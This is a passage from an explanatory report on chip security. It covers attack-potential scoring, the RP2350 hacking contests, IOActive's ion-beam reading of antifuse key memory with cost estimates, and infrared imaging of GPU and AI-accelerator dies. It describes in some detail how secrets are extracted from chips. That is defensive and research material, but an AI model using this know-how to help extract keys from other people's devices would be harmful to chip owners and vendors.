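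The attack was also likely to be detected, but only if someone later inspected the chip. Slides for a lecture in Newcastle upon Tyne, *Hardware Security of Semiconductor Chips* (2011), note that invasive attacks leave evidence of tampering or destroy the device.

Infineon already had a successor, the SLE 78 family, and announced in June 2010 that it had been certified at a higher level (Infineon, 2010). The new chips were designed to keep data encrypted even inside the processor, which would deny an attacker the unencrypted instructions that Tarnovsky had recorded.

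### How certification scores an attack

Readers can check the claim that certification had never promised immunity against the scoring rules of Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of products. A laboratory attacks the product, and a certification body reviews the results. BSI (2009), Germany's federal information-security office, certified an Infineon TPM against attackers of "moderate" potential, one step below the top level. Two months before the talk, Infineon (2009) advertised the certificate as the result of the "most stringent security tests currently defined for PC security". The press reports give the family of the chip Tarnovsky attacked but not the exact TPM model, so it may not have been the certified version.

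Evaluators of smart cards and similar chips give an attack points for difficulty. *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft of the European rules from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists the points for each factor. Evaluators score the attack twice and add the results. The identification score covers working out the attack and making it succeed once, and the exploitation score covers repeating it on another chip with full instructions.

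The table gives an illustrative, unofficial rating of Tarnovsky's attack under the 2025 draft. It assumes that he used 10 to 29 chips to develop the attack and needed fewer than 10 to repeat it.

| Factor | Tarnovsky's case | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Over a month, then under a day | 5 | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| Knowledge of the target | Public information only | 0 | 0 |
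| Access to samples | 10 to 29 chips, then fewer than 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment | Bespoke, the category for rare or very expensive tools | 5 | 6 |
| Total | | 16 | 13 |

The sum is 29. A chip resists moderate attackers if its easiest known attack scores 25 to 30, and "high" attackers if that attack scores 31 or more. By this score, Tarnovsky's attack was consistent with a certificate at the moderate level, and Infineon's defence of the certificate was fair.

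Some of the points are debatable. If Tarnovsky used more than 100 chips, the score rises to 31, enough for the top level. The rules also let evaluators reconsider the equipment category when an attacker can rent the machine. Moving the FIB down one category would lower the score to 25, the bottom of the moderate band. The rating therefore depends partly on the market for old laboratory equipment, and ENISA expects the tables to need revision as tools become cheaper and easier to get.

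Evaluators also have less time than a determined outsider. ENISA says an evaluator is unlikely to spend more than three months attacking a product, and must then estimate how long the complete attack would take. Tarnovsky spent at least six months on one family of chips.

Secrecy about the design can earn points too. In a worked example from CryptoExperts (2015), extracting an AES key by statistical analysis scores 26 points, six of them for closely guarded knowledge of the chip. If that knowledge leaked, the same attack would score 20 and the chip would drop two bands, from moderate to basic. Tarnovsky's attack gets no such points because he worked out what he needed from the silicon.

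A shared secret reduces the score further. Under ENISA's general rule, an attack earns no exploitation points if the first success reveals a master key common to all the chips, because nobody has to repeat the work. Tarnovsky's attack would then score 16 instead of 29. The chip would get the lowest rating in the scheme, one point above the scores that earn no rating, even though its mesh, sensors and encrypted memory are unchanged.

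## Keys read from a 2024 microcontroller: the RP2350 challenge

Infineon relied on certification laboratories to judge how hard its chips were to break, but Raspberry Pi, a British company known for small, cheap computers, invited the public to try to break its chip. In August 2024 it launched the RP2350, a microcontroller that sells for about a dollar, and offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract a secret stored inside it.

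### What was hidden, and why

The basic RP2350 can't store its owner's program, so it loads the program from a separate flash chip, which anyone can unsolder and copy. Raspberry Pi therefore gave it a secure boot system. A company that builds the RP2350 into a product signs its program with a private key and stores a fingerprint of the matching public key in the chip's antifuse memory. The RP2350 then runs only programs with a valid signature. The company can also encrypt the program and use the same memory to store the decryption key, which, unlike the fingerprint, must be kept secret.

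The contest secret was a 128-bit number, the size of a common encryption key. Contestants stored it in the antifuse memory of their own chips, switched on secure boot and locked the part of the memory that held it, using software that Raspberry Pi supplied. They then had to extract the number.

Raspberry Pi's *Security through transparency* explains that the company wanted to find and fix weaknesses before the chip went into many secure products. It launched the contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference whose 30,000 badges each contained an RP2350. Contestants had 30 days, according to Raspberry Pi's *Can you hack our new chip?*

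Nobody claimed the prize in that time, so Raspberry Pi doubled it to $20,000 and extended the deadline to the end of the year, as announced in *30,000 badges and still no hack?* The first month was a poor test of the chip, because few people could get one to experiment on. One reader commented that they hadn't wanted to make permanent changes to their badge, and couldn't buy another board in the United States until the week before. One of the eventual winners sent Raspberry Pi full details of its attack in September 2024, but the company didn't announce the results until four months later.

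In January 2025 Raspberry Pi announced four winning entries and paid $20,000 for each, although the rules provided for a single prize. Hextree, a security firm that had helped run the contest, had separately found a fifth weakness while testing the chip for Raspberry Pi. All five attacks required physical access to the chip.

Three of the winners made a running chip malfunction at a critical moment so that one of its protections failed. Aedan Cullen disturbed the power to the antifuse memory, Marius Muench of the University of Birmingham disturbed the main supply voltage, and Kévin Courdesses fired a laser at the back of the die. Hextree used electromagnetic pulses. Raspberry Pi's announcement gives no prices for this equipment, but Courdesses built the laser system from scratch on a limited budget and published its manufacturing files (courk, *Laser Fault Injection on a Budget*, 2025). Keysight's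 *Security Highlight* (2025) also describes the system as low-cost, and Raspberry Pi concluded that it had overestimated the cost and complexity of laser attacks. *Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) lists Cullen and Courdesses as independent. The work still took skill and patience. Muench spent several months on it and followed many dead ends.

The fourth winner was a team of five at IOActive, the security consultancy that Tarnovsky had joined by 2013. They read the memory cells directly while the chip was switched off.

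### Why antifuses looked safe

Several kinds of memory can be written once after a chip leaves the factory. The simplest uses fuses, thin strips that melt when a large current passes through them. The gap left by a melted strip is visible under an electron microscope, or under an optical microscope on some old chips. An antifuse starts as two conductors separated by an insulator, and breaking down the insulator joins them.

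Each antifuse cell in the RP2350's memory is a modified transistor. In an ordinary transistor, the channel under the gate joins two doped regions, the source and the drain. The antifuse cell has a source but no separate drain, and its gate extends over the far end of the channel, where the insulator beneath it is thinner.

While the thin insulator is intact, the far end of the channel connects to nothing, and the cell holds a zero. To write a one, the chip applies a voltage high enough to puncture the thin insulator but too low to damage the thicker insulator under the rest of the gate. The puncture permanently connects the gate to the channel.

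The gates in a row share one word line. To read a cell, the chip raises the voltage on its word line, which switches on the cell's transistor. If the cell has been written, current flows from the gate through the puncture and along the channel to the bit line, raising the bit line's voltage. An unwritten cell has no puncture for current to pass through, so the bit line stays low.

The puncture is too small for an SEM to show, so written and unwritten cells look the same in an ordinary electron image. An SEM typically resolves 1 to 20 nanometres, and some manufacturers had already thinned this kind of insulator to about one nanometre more than 20 years ago. A transmission electron microscope, which passes electrons through a very thin slice of material, can show the damage. However, someone has to cut a slice through each cell of interest.

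Many people took this to mean that the data was safe. Synopsys, which designed the RP2350's antifuse memory, advertised its contents as "virtually impossible to detect". *Extraction of Secrets from 40nm CMOS Gate Dielectric Breakdown Antifuses* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) cites similar claims from academic work and mentions a well-known security-testing firm that assumed attackers could easily read flash, ROM and ordinary fuses, but not antifuses.

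Some of this confidence came from bad estimates. A trade article from 2000 assumed that cutting a slice through one antifuse would use up a whole die, so reading a chip with 800,000 antifuses would destroy 800,000 copies of it. Zonenberg and colleagues put the number at a few dozen at most, because a focused ion beam (FIB) can cut out one cell while damaging only a few of its neighbours.

### Making the bits visible

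The IOActive team reasoned that a written cell must differ electrically from an unwritten one, or the chip couldn't read its own memory. To photograph that difference, they chose passive voltage contrast, a method engineers already used to find faults in chips.

When an electron or ion beam hits a surface, it knocks loose slow electrons, which a detector collects to form the picture. A positively charged spot pulls many of these electrons back before they reach the detector, so it looks dark, while a neutral or negative spot looks bright. The beam also leaves charge where it lands, and this charge builds up unless it can drain into the body of the chip. The brightness of a spot therefore shows whether it is connected to the body of the chip. The method is called passive because the beam supplies all the charge, without anyone powering the chip or attaching a probe.

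The team removed the wiring above the antifuse memory, which exposed the small metal contacts that had linked the cells to their bit lines. Under an electron beam, all the contacts looked alike. The beam left negative charge on the word lines, which held the transistors off and kept charge from escaping through the punctures in written cells.

A FIB fires positive ions, which gave the word lines a slight positive charge and partly switched on the transistors. In a written cell, charge that landed on the contact could then drain through the channel and the puncture, so the contact looked bright. In an unwritten cell, the charge could not drain easily, so the contact looked dark. The two kinds of contact differed by more than 100 shades of grey, enough for software to tell them apart reliably.

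The team had expected written cells to look dark, because a one produces a high voltage when the chip reads its own memory, and high voltages look dark in this kind of image. Zonenberg and colleagues propose that the beam charged the word lines enough to let the transistors conduct weakly, but not enough to raise the voltage at the contacts. They haven't proved this explanation, but the readings don't depend on it, because the team tested the method on chips it had filled with known data.

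The method works because the microscope only has to distinguish one contact from the next, not resolve the puncture. The white paper *RP2350 Hacking Challenge* (Zonenberg, Moor and colleagues, 2025) reports that each cell measures about 571 by 438 nanometres. The contacts are hundreds of times further apart than the insulator is thick.

Switching the chip off also removes many of the obstacles Tarnovsky faced. IOActive's chip had no power, and most of the wiring above its memory was gone, so Zonenberg and colleagues think an active shield like Infineon's would do little to stop this attack. An antifuse keeps its data without power, unlike Capcom's battery-powered memory.

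The team destroyed the data in one experiment by removing layers with a beam of argon ions, which left an excellent surface but turned every bit in the memory into a one. After that, they used mechanical polishing for most of the work. They don't know how much ion-beam treatment the memory can withstand, and nobody has suggested that designers could use the effect as a defence.

### Two chips and three days

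Raspberry Pi made the RP2350 on a 40-nanometre process at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. IOActive chose it partly because the team couldn't afford to make its own test chip. The team wanted a cheap product with a large antifuse memory that it could fill with its own data, from a supplier that didn't require a confidentiality agreement. The contest also suggested that Raspberry Pi would cooperate if the attack worked.

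The memory was easy to find because the public data sheet gives its width as 24 bits, and one corner of the die had an array with 24 columns. The array and its supporting circuits take up less than a tenth of a square millimetre, or about 1.4% of the die, so scratches elsewhere didn't matter. Exposing one clean patch is much easier than removing every layer evenly across a modern chip.

They still had to work out which cell held which bit. They programmed test chips with patterns that would look different if a section was mirrored or out of order, including a cat's face and an arrow pointing to where the contest secret would be. Each column held 4,096 bits, one from every word in the memory. Mapping the whole memory took two chips and about three days in the laboratory, including preparation.

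The white paper estimates that a skilled attacker starting from nothing would need one to two weeks to study the chip and develop the method on blank samples. After that, a target chip would take about a day to prepare and a few hours of beam time to read, or one to two days altogether. The team read all 2,048 pairs of cells in one column in about an hour, including the final stage of removing metal but not the earlier opening and polishing. At that rate, all 24 columns would take about a day.

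In principle the attacker needs only one chip that contains the secret. The white paper advises getting several because the work can damage a chip, but spares don't help when each device has its own key.

Cheap practice chips helped here as much as they had helped CAPS0ff with arcade games. Anyone can buy an RP2350, write a known pattern into it and see how the pattern appears on the die. A memory that only the manufacturer could write would be harder to read, because an attacker would have fewer known patterns to compare.

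IOActive published the complete memory map, arguing that leaving it out would delay an attacker by only three days and that publishing it would help others test their own products. Raspberry Pi and IOActive had agreed on the timing, so this disclosure went more smoothly than the Mifare disclosure, which the researchers and NXP had disputed. When a reader of the January announcement asked whether openness would also publicise the attacks, Raspberry Pi's Eben Upton said that it would and that the best policy might change as more vulnerable devices came into use.

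### What the paired cells conceal

The attack reads only the logical OR of two neighbouring bits, because their cells share a contact and the ion beam switches both on together. A dark contact means that both cells hold zeros, but a bright contact means only that at least one cell holds a one. In its announcement, Raspberry Pi therefore credits IOActive with having "almost" shown that the data could be extracted.

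How much this protects a key depends on what is stored in the words that share its contacts. The RP2350 divides its memory into pages of 64 words, and each word shares its contacts with the word 32 places away. If the words paired with a key are blank, the combined value is the key itself. Zonenberg and colleagues think this will be common, because the chip sets access permissions for a whole page at a time, which encourages designers to give each key its own page. The contest secret occupied only eight words of its page.

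If the opposite cells hold another random key, the attacker learns much less. About a quarter of the pairs will be dark. For a 128-bit key, that reveals about 32 zeros and leaves about 96 bits uncertain, far too many to guess. According to the white paper, the combined value might sometimes narrow the search enough for guessing to work. This is plausible if most of the opposite cells are blank, but not if they hold random data.

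Zonenberg and colleagues have tried to separate the pairs by connecting half the word lines to ground, so that only one cell in each pair would switch on. In slides from August 2025, they report that the first experiment failed and that they hadn't had time to try again. Adjusting the beam to make two ones look brighter than one had also failed. They still believe that separation is possible, and Raspberry Pi's engineers seem to agree, since they recommend storing keys in a way that would withstand it.

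### What it costs to read a key

Before this work, slicing was the obvious way to read an antifuse. A commercial laboratory quoted IOActive slightly over $3,000 to cut out and photograph one sample, and each sample would take roughly a day. At one cell per sample, reading a 256-bit key would cost about $768,000, even if the attacker already knew where the key was stored.

Zonenberg and colleagues acknowledge that one slice might expose several neighbouring bits. If it exposed eight, the cost would fall to about $96,000. Another existing method is to touch each cell with microscopic needles and measure its resistance. This is cheaper than slicing when the key is short and its location is known, but it's too slow to read a whole memory.

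A FIB costs several hundred thousand dollars to buy and tens of thousands a year to run, but an attacker can hire one. The University of Washington charged commercial users $200 an hour for its instrument and $165 an hour for a member of staff, or $365 an hour for both. The table uses that rate and counts "a few hours" of beam time as five.

| Method | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing, 256-bit key | One cell per slice | $768,000 |
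| Slicing, 256-bit key | Eight cells per slice | $96,000 |
| Hired FIB, one key | 5 hours with staff | $1,825 |
| Hired FIB, whole memory | 24 hours with staff | $8,760 |

The FIB figures exclude the equipment for opening and polishing the chip, the wages of someone who knows how to do it, and the time spent learning. A first-time attacker who spent a 40-hour week on the hired instrument while developing the method would pay another $14,600. IOActive's summary is that "a few k$ of FIB time goes a long way".

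The result belongs at the second level of equipment, the rented instrument, although IOActive used its own FIB. It doesn't show that a beginner with $2,000 could do the same, because IOActive has a silicon laboratory with professional staff and the paper assumes an expert attacker.

The cost of reading a chip matters most when every unit of a product uses the same decryption key. An attacker could then spend about $16,400 on learning the method and reading one chip, and decrypt the program in every unit. If a thousand units each had their own key, reading them all would cost about $1.8 million in beam time, take one person four to eight working years at one to two days per chip, and destroy every unit.

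IOActive's *Novel Invasive Attack on One-Time-Programmable Antifuse Memory* (2025) likewise finds no significant additional risk for designs that give each device its own key.

### The authors' remedies

The quickest remedy needs no new hardware. Whoever programs the chip can store the opposite of each key bit in the paired cell, so that every pair holds one 1 and one 0. Every contact then looks bright, and the picture reveals nothing about the key. This doubles the memory needed, but a key is only a few hundred bits long. Users also have to invert the bits that the chip adds for error correction, or those could leak information.

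This protection would fail if someone learned to read the paired cells separately. The second remedy would make such an attack harder by spreading the secret over many pages. The chip would combine the pieces into the key, for example with a hash, a calculation whose result changes completely if any part of the input is wrong. An attacker would then have to isolate word lines across most of the memory. Zonenberg and colleagues want this to require, in effect, a separate FIB repair for nearly all 2,048 word lines, with each repair risking the data.

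For future chips, they recommend encrypting the antifuses' contents with a key built into the ordinary logic. A memory stands out on a die because of its regular pattern, but a key in the logic would be hidden among millions of gates and take more work to find. However, every chip of that design would have the same key, making it another shared secret. Nohl's team found Mifare Classic's cipher in a much smaller circuit by looking for the parts that a cipher had to contain, and someone who did the same here would only have to do it once.

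The strongest remedy is to avoid storing valuable, long-lived secrets in the chip. Designers can give each device its own key, or store a public key, which is useless to a thief. The RP2350's secure boot already relies on a public key, so IOActive's attack reveals encrypted software but doesn't let anyone run altered software on other people's chips.

Zonenberg and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't assume any memory is unreadable. In their slides, they also say that any secret in on-chip memory "can and will be extracted". The advice is sensible, but the second claim goes beyond their evidence. They tested one memory design on one manufacturing process, and they still haven't shown how to separate the paired bits.

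### Revised chips and a second contest

Raspberry Pi released a revised version of the chip, A4, in July 2025. Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge* reports that A4 fixes the weaknesses found by Cullen, Muench, Courdesses and Hextree. The company made the fixes by changing some of the wiring layers, including those that hold the boot ROM, without redesigning the transistors underneath. It stopped making the original version and withdrew the remaining stock from sale, but couldn't repair the chips already inside customers' products.

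The revision doesn't fix the antifuse weakness, which lies in the memory cells. Raspberry Pi promised written advice on storing secrets so that neither the published attack nor a future one that could read the paired cells separately would reveal them. It said at the time it had no plans for another revision.

The A4's other defences have since failed at least once. In September 2026, *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* described how Ledger Donjon, the security laboratory of a company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys, recovered a secret from an A4 chip set up according to the contest rules. The laboratory aimed a laser at the running chip, using about $250,000 of equipment. That is far more than a limited personal budget, but it doesn't show that the revision raised the minimum cost of an attack by that much, because a professional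 laboratory has little reason to look for the cheapest method.

Raspberry Pi had announced a second contest along with the A4, offering $20,000 for a side-channel attack on the software that decrypts programs as the chip starts. In such an attack, someone measures a by-product of the calculation, such as the chip's power consumption, often over hundreds of thousands of runs, and works out the key from small variations in the measurements. The rules in *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2025) excluded passive voltage contrast and other ways of imaging the antifuse memory.

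After almost six months without a winner, Raspberry Pi made its *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* easier by switching off one of the main defences, which shuffles the order of the calculations. The company's own tests had found a difference between a key of all zeros and one of all ones, but nothing that would help much with a real key. Raspberry Pi extended the deadline to April 2026 and later to 31 October 2026. As of early December, it doesn't appear to have announced a winner or a final result.

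The lack of a winner is mildly encouraging, since the first contest had four winners in under five months and Raspberry Pi said that several teams were working on the second (Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 hacking challenge 2*). But one reader thought the prize was much too low to attract people with the necessary skill. An unclaimed prize could mean either that the defence is strong or that the reward isn't worth the effort.

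No one seems to have publicly extended IOActive's method to other memories. The company considers it highly likely that every product with the same family of Synopsys memory on TSMC's 40-nanometre process is vulnerable. It also expects the method to work on antifuses from other designers and on other processes, but as of January 2025 it hadn't tested any. These could include antifuses that hold keys on AI accelerators. Some could be easier to read than the RP2350's, because if each cell has its own contact, there are no pairs to separate. In that case, Zonenberg and colleagues expect their existing technique to recover every bit.

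## Photographing modern graphics processors in infrared

AI accelerators are roughly a hundred times larger than the RP2350 and have much finer features, so a method that works on the RP2350 may not work on them. But hobbyists have photographed some closely related chips. Some hobbyists photograph them in infrared through the back of the die, which leaves the chip working. The pictures show a processor's layout, but not its keys or programs.

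### What amateurs have photographed

Bosch credited Fritzchens Fritz for pictures of the Pentium II in his work on old Intel microcode. In 2020 Fritz photographed Nvidia's GA102, the processor in the GeForce RTX 3090 graphics card, and PC Gamer published the picture in its *die shots* section that December. Samsung made the GA102 on an 8-nanometre process, and it has 28.3 billion transistors on 628.4 square millimetres of silicon, according to Mujtaba in *NVIDIA's Flagship Ampere Gaming GPU "GA102" Gets Beautiful Die Shot*.

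Fritz only had to take off the card's cooler, because the GA102 has no metal lid covering its silicon. TechPowerUp noted that infrared made it unnecessary to "shove off the top". Another enthusiast, Locuza, then labelled the parts of the chip. Nvidia had already published figures such as the full design's 84 processing units in seven clusters, which presumably made the labelling easier.

McMaster's pictures of the Raspberry Pi 5's main processor took more work and destroyed the chips. Geerling writes in *Die shots and transistor-level debugging on Raspberry Pi 5* that he donated several of the computers and some money. McMaster had trouble getting a clean specimen of the 16-nanometre processor, but he polished off its protective plastic, photographed the metal beneath, and etched down to the bare silicon for another view. The four processor cores are easy to spot, but none of the pictures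 shows a transistor. A small grid of marks suggests that the chip has 11 layers above the silicon.

The 12-nanometre test chip that McMaster photographed in 2023 was an open-source design made by GlobalFoundries. Posting as johndmcmaster, he asked forum readers for more chips from the same process for a research project.

Amateurs can get hold of new consumer chips before they go on sale. In May 2025, a month before Nintendo launched the Switch 2, the YouTube channel Geekerwan published pictures of its Nvidia processor. heise online's *Switch 2* reports that eight processor cores were visible. PC Gamer's *Check out this brilliant video breaking open a bricked Nintendo Switch 2* explains that the chip came from a dead circuit board, so Geekerwan had nothing to lose by polishing it. Writing in the chip's metal showed that Nvidia had finished the design in 2021.

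Enthusiasts sometimes share pictures that other people took. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA GB202 "Blackwell" Die Exposed, Shows the Massive 24,576 CUDA Core Configuration* (2025) credits its picture of the GB202, an Nvidia flagship graphics chip, to the general manager of ASUS China. An enthusiast called Kurnal only added the labels. For data-centre accelerators, the recent images come from TechInsights, a laboratory that sells its analyses. Its *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) covers a chip taken from a Supermicro server, and its *AMD Instinct MI350X Processor Floorplan Analysis* (2025) followed five months later.

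| Chip | Used in | Who produced the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GA102 | Graphics cards | Fritz, an amateur |
| Broadcom BCM2712 | Raspberry Pi 5 | McMaster, with donated boards and money |
| GlobalFoundries 12 nm test chip | Research | McMaster |
| Nvidia T239 | Nintendo Switch 2 | Geekerwan, a YouTube channel |
| Nvidia GB202 | Graphics cards | Supplied by an ASUS executive, labelled by an amateur |
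| Nvidia B200 | AI data centres | TechInsights, a commercial laboratory |
| AMD MI350X | AI data centres | TechInsights |

No amateur picture of the circuits in a B200 or an MI350X appears to be public. When Nvidia's earlier H100 accelerator came out, Locuza had only a photograph of the module to work from. HotHardware's *NVIDIA H100 Hopper GPU With 80GB HBM3 Gets Pictured* reports that he used it to estimate the die's area at 822.88 square millimetres. The obstacle is probably access, because most accelerators go straight into data centres, while graphics cards end up in homes and on second-hand markets. Taking an infrared picture doesn't damage the chip, so a hobbyist would only need to borrow an accelerator.

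Fritz has continued to photograph new processors. The pictures of Zen 5 in TweakTown's *Check out these beautiful high-res die shots of AMD's new Zen 5* show that AMD rearranged the vertical connections to an extra memory die.

### Why infrared passes through silicon

Light comes in packets called photons, which carry less energy at longer wavelengths. Silicon readily absorbs only photons with enough energy to free an electron, about 1.12 electronvolts. A photon's energy in electronvolts is 1,240 divided by its wavelength in nanometres, so the threshold is a wavelength of about 1,107 nanometres. Visible light has wavelengths of roughly 400 to 700 nanometres, so silicon absorbs it and looks opaque.

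Huang (2023) explains in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that silicon gradually goes from opaque to transparent as the wavelength of light increases from 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and that it is as clear as a pane of glass at longer wavelengths.

The camera's sensor is also silicon and detects light by absorbing it, so the photographer needs a wavelength that can pass through the die but that the sensor can still detect. At 1,000 nanometres, a sensor has about a tenth of its best sensitivity, and silicon 0.3 millimetres thick passes about a tenth of the light. The picture is about 100 times dimmer than one in visible light, but a stronger lamp and an exposure of several seconds can make up the difference. Huang mostly uses lamps of 1,050 to 1,070 nanometres, because glare from the chip's outer surface obscures the picture at shorter wavelengths and the sensor detects too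 little light at longer ones.

Infrared photography also depends on the package. It suits flip chips, which lie with the plain back of the silicon facing up. Phone makers use small flip chips with no plastic over them, and large processors often come in a similar package that leaves the back exposed, so both can be photographed from behind without using acid. The maker of a large processor may also thin and polish the silicon to help it shed heat, which makes the picture clearer.

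The back also gives a better view of the logic. From the front, the thick metal grid that distributes power hides most of what lies below. Infrared light from behind reaches the transistors first and reflects off the lowest layer of metal.

On some chips, a plastic package, metal lid, paint or film blocks the view until someone removes it. Some chips are also hard to photograph because their manufacturers, including Intel, use more heavily doped silicon, which scatters too much of the light.

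### Huang's low-cost version

Andrew "bunnie" Huang calls his method IRIS, for "Infra-Red, In Situ". "In situ" means the chip stays on its circuit board. The idea came partly from a 2018 paper by Lohrke and colleagues, who had looked through the back of a chip with Hamamatsu's Phemos-1000, a laser-scanning machine that costs roughly a million dollars. Huang then came across pictures that Fritz had taken with an ordinary Sony camera.

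Consumer cameras have a filter that blocks infrared because it would spoil the colours. Huang's blog post *Infra-Red, In Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* shows how to remove the filter from a $180 inspection camera in a few minutes. The only other equipment needed is a stand and an infrared lamp. In *IRIS*, a December 2024 talk, Huang put the cost of a manual set-up at under €300, about a three-thousandth of the price of the Phemos.

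The manual version is fiddly, and Huang says every sharp picture in the 2023 paper was picked from dozens of mostly blurred ones. An automated version, which costs about €5,000, moves the microscope and lamp and adjusts the focus. It runs on an open-source motion platform, and its fine-focus stage cost under $200 because Huang built it from vibration parts made for cars. Stitching about 200 pictures together takes 10 to 15 minutes, with some manual cleanup.

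According to bunnie studios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, the machine photographs a square millimetre in seconds. At five seconds per square millimetre, it would photograph the whole GA102 in under an hour.

The comparison with the Phemos makes the cheap equipment look better than it is, because the Phemos can do more than take pictures. Lohrke and colleagues used its laser to extract a key from an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware, cites this work among the optical attacks that have leaked FPGA keys. Huang's camera can reproduce the Phemos's images but not this attack. But a chip whose bare back can be photographed lets in a laser just as easily, and Courdesses showed with the RP2350 that an individual can build a laser system on a limited budget.

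### What the picture shows

A microscope can't separate two details that are too close together. The smallest distance it can resolve is about the wavelength divided by twice the numerical aperture, a number that describes how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For Huang's wavelength and a lens with a numerical aperture of 0.5, this gives

1,070 nm ÷ (2 × 0.5) = 1,070 nm, or 1.07 micrometres.

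Huang's best early pictures had 1.13 micrometres to a pixel, which he judged to be around the limit.

A typical logic gate on a 28-nanometre process is about 0.8 micrometres tall, which is already too small to make out clearly. The GA102 averages 45 million transistors per square millimetre, so a square with sides equal to the resolution limit of 1.07 micrometres covers about 50 transistors, enough for a dozen simple gates. Raising the numerical aperture to 0.9, close to the most a lens can achieve in air, would reduce the resolution limit to 0.59 micrometres and leave about 16 transistors in each square.

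Larger structures are clear enough that Huang can count the processor cores, memory blocks, input and output circuits and analogue converters on a chip. Even on processes below 10 nanometres, he expects to measure a memory array to within a few rows or columns, which is enough to estimate how much memory a block holds. Tom's Hardware's *GB202 die shot beautifully showcases Blackwell in all its glory* uses the labelled picture of the GB202 to point out individual 2-megabyte pieces of cache in the middle of the die.

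The picture shows little of the wiring above the lowest metal layer. It can't show the contents of a memory, because each cell is too small and usually holds its bit as an electrical state with no visible shape. It also doesn't show which parts of the chip are switched on. For example, the GB202 has 128 megabytes of cache, but the RTX 5090 card uses only 96.

An attacker might still use an infrared picture as a map to choose where to aim an ion beam or a laser, without using up a chip to make it. Tarnovsky planned his attack on a working Infineon chip by stripping and photographing dead ones, and IOActive recognised the RP2350's antifuse memory by counting its columns. The attacker would still have to work out which of many small blocks mattered, and nobody has published such a search on a current accelerator.

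Features smaller than the resolution limit still scatter light in a pattern that changes with the angle of the lamp, so Huang's automated machine takes pictures under different lighting to get somewhat more detail. A reader of bunnie studios passed on a suggestion that a silicon lens pressed against the chip might resolve 50 to 65 nanometres. That seems optimistic. Light's wavelength is about 3.5 times shorter inside silicon than in air, so the formula gives a limit of roughly 150 nanometres even for a perfect lens.

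### The labour of a full reconstruction

A scanning electron microscope (SEM) can resolve single transistors on modern chips. Geerling took a Raspberry Pi 5 processor to the German company Kleindiek Nanotechnik, where engineers placed three probes on one transistor inside an SEM and measured its current. The chip's layers had come apart "like a book" while the engineers were preparing it, but the transistors they tested still worked.

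An electron microscope images only the surface, so someone has to expose each layer in turn. The remaining steps are the same as for the Mifare card, where Nohl's team traced only a small cipher.

Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, photographed the lowest layer of a 28-nanometre chip from behind with an SEM. The microscope took about 36 hours to cover the 0.962 square millimetres they studied, which held 1.47 million logic cells. The GA102 is 653 times larger than that area. At the same speed, one layer would take roughly 23,500 hours, or two years and eight months without a break. Eleven layers, the number McMaster's pictures suggest for the Raspberry Pi processor, would take nearly 30 years.

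This figure could be far too high or far too low. The GA102's smaller transistors would need finer and slower scans, but the thick upper wiring would need less detail. A laboratory could run several microscopes at once, and commercial instruments may be much faster. The GA102 also contains 84 copies of the same processing unit, so a reverse engineer would have to trace only one.

Recognising the parts is also difficult. If software correctly identified 99.99% of a billion gates, it would still make 100,000 mistakes. Dust and uneven polishing cause many recognition errors, and an error in one stage carries over into the next. Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will always have to correct some results, and say that perfect results require several specimens of the same chip. Better image recognition might make manual correction unnecessary, but the dies would still have to be polished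 evenly.

Published research lags well behind chip manufacturing. Most of the papers in the survey that name a process node cover chips between 180 and 28 nanometres. Only four cover nodes of 22 nanometres or below, and none covers the newest type of transistor, which entered production around 2022. The survey attributes this to the need for skilled people and multi-million-dollar equipment, and says that the field has no broad hobbyist community to share the work. Companies and governments can presumably do more than they publish.

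Chips also keep gaining transistors. *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Rubin accelerator has 336 billion. That is almost 12 times as many as the GA102 has.

An accelerator's size protects its whole design much better than it protects one small part. A circuit that stores a key or checks a licence might occupy a square millimetre or less. At the speed Puschner and colleagues achieved, photographing one layer of a square millimetre would take a day and a half. The attacker would still have to expose many thin layers without ruining that spot, but could ignore damage to the rest of the die, as with the RP2350.

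### Checking that a chip is genuine

Huang developed IRIS to protect the owner of a chip. A courier, distributor or factory could replace a chip with an altered one, and the buyer can normally check only the label. Inspecting a chip with an SEM destroys it, so a buyer can examine a sample this way but not a chip they intend to use. X-ray ptychography can image transistors without damaging the chip, but it needs an X-ray source the size of a building.

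An infrared picture can show that a chip has an extra processor core or block of memory. Huang's example is a network chip with a hidden addition that records a few kilobytes of traffic and sends them out on a secret signal. He estimates that producing it would cost an attacker less than $300,000 up front, and says that comparing its picture with one of a genuine chip would easily expose it.

Detecting smaller additions also requires an electrical test. Most chips contain scan chains, which link their flip-flops (one-bit stores) into long lines. A tester loads a pattern of bits, runs the logic on it and reads the result. Manufacturers use this to find defects. The test alone is poor protection against sabotage, because a malicious circuit can detect the test and produce the correct output while it runs.

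Cheating in this way takes extra gates, because the malicious circuit has to keep track of the test and include an honest copy of whatever it replaced. An infrared picture limits how many extra gates could be present, even if it can't show each one. The designer can then make the test so demanding that faking the answers would need more circuitry than could go unnoticed in the picture. One way is to divide the scan chain into segments and feed them patterns that can't be predicted from one another.

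The test must be more demanding for chips made on finer processes. At 130 nanometres, Huang can see individual gates and has a reasonable chance of counting them all, so a simple test may be enough. At 22 nanometres, he estimates that IRIS can limit the additions to a couple of dozen flip-flops. On the most advanced processes, the test would have to force a cheat to use hundreds of gates.

The 22-nanometre figure is Huang's judgement from the pictures, and he hasn't tested it on chips with hidden changes. The figure may improve, because the rough back of the chip he used blurred the image. When he published the estimate in 2024, he was still trying to train software to count the gates.

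| Change to the chip | Does an infrared picture reveal it? |
|---|---|
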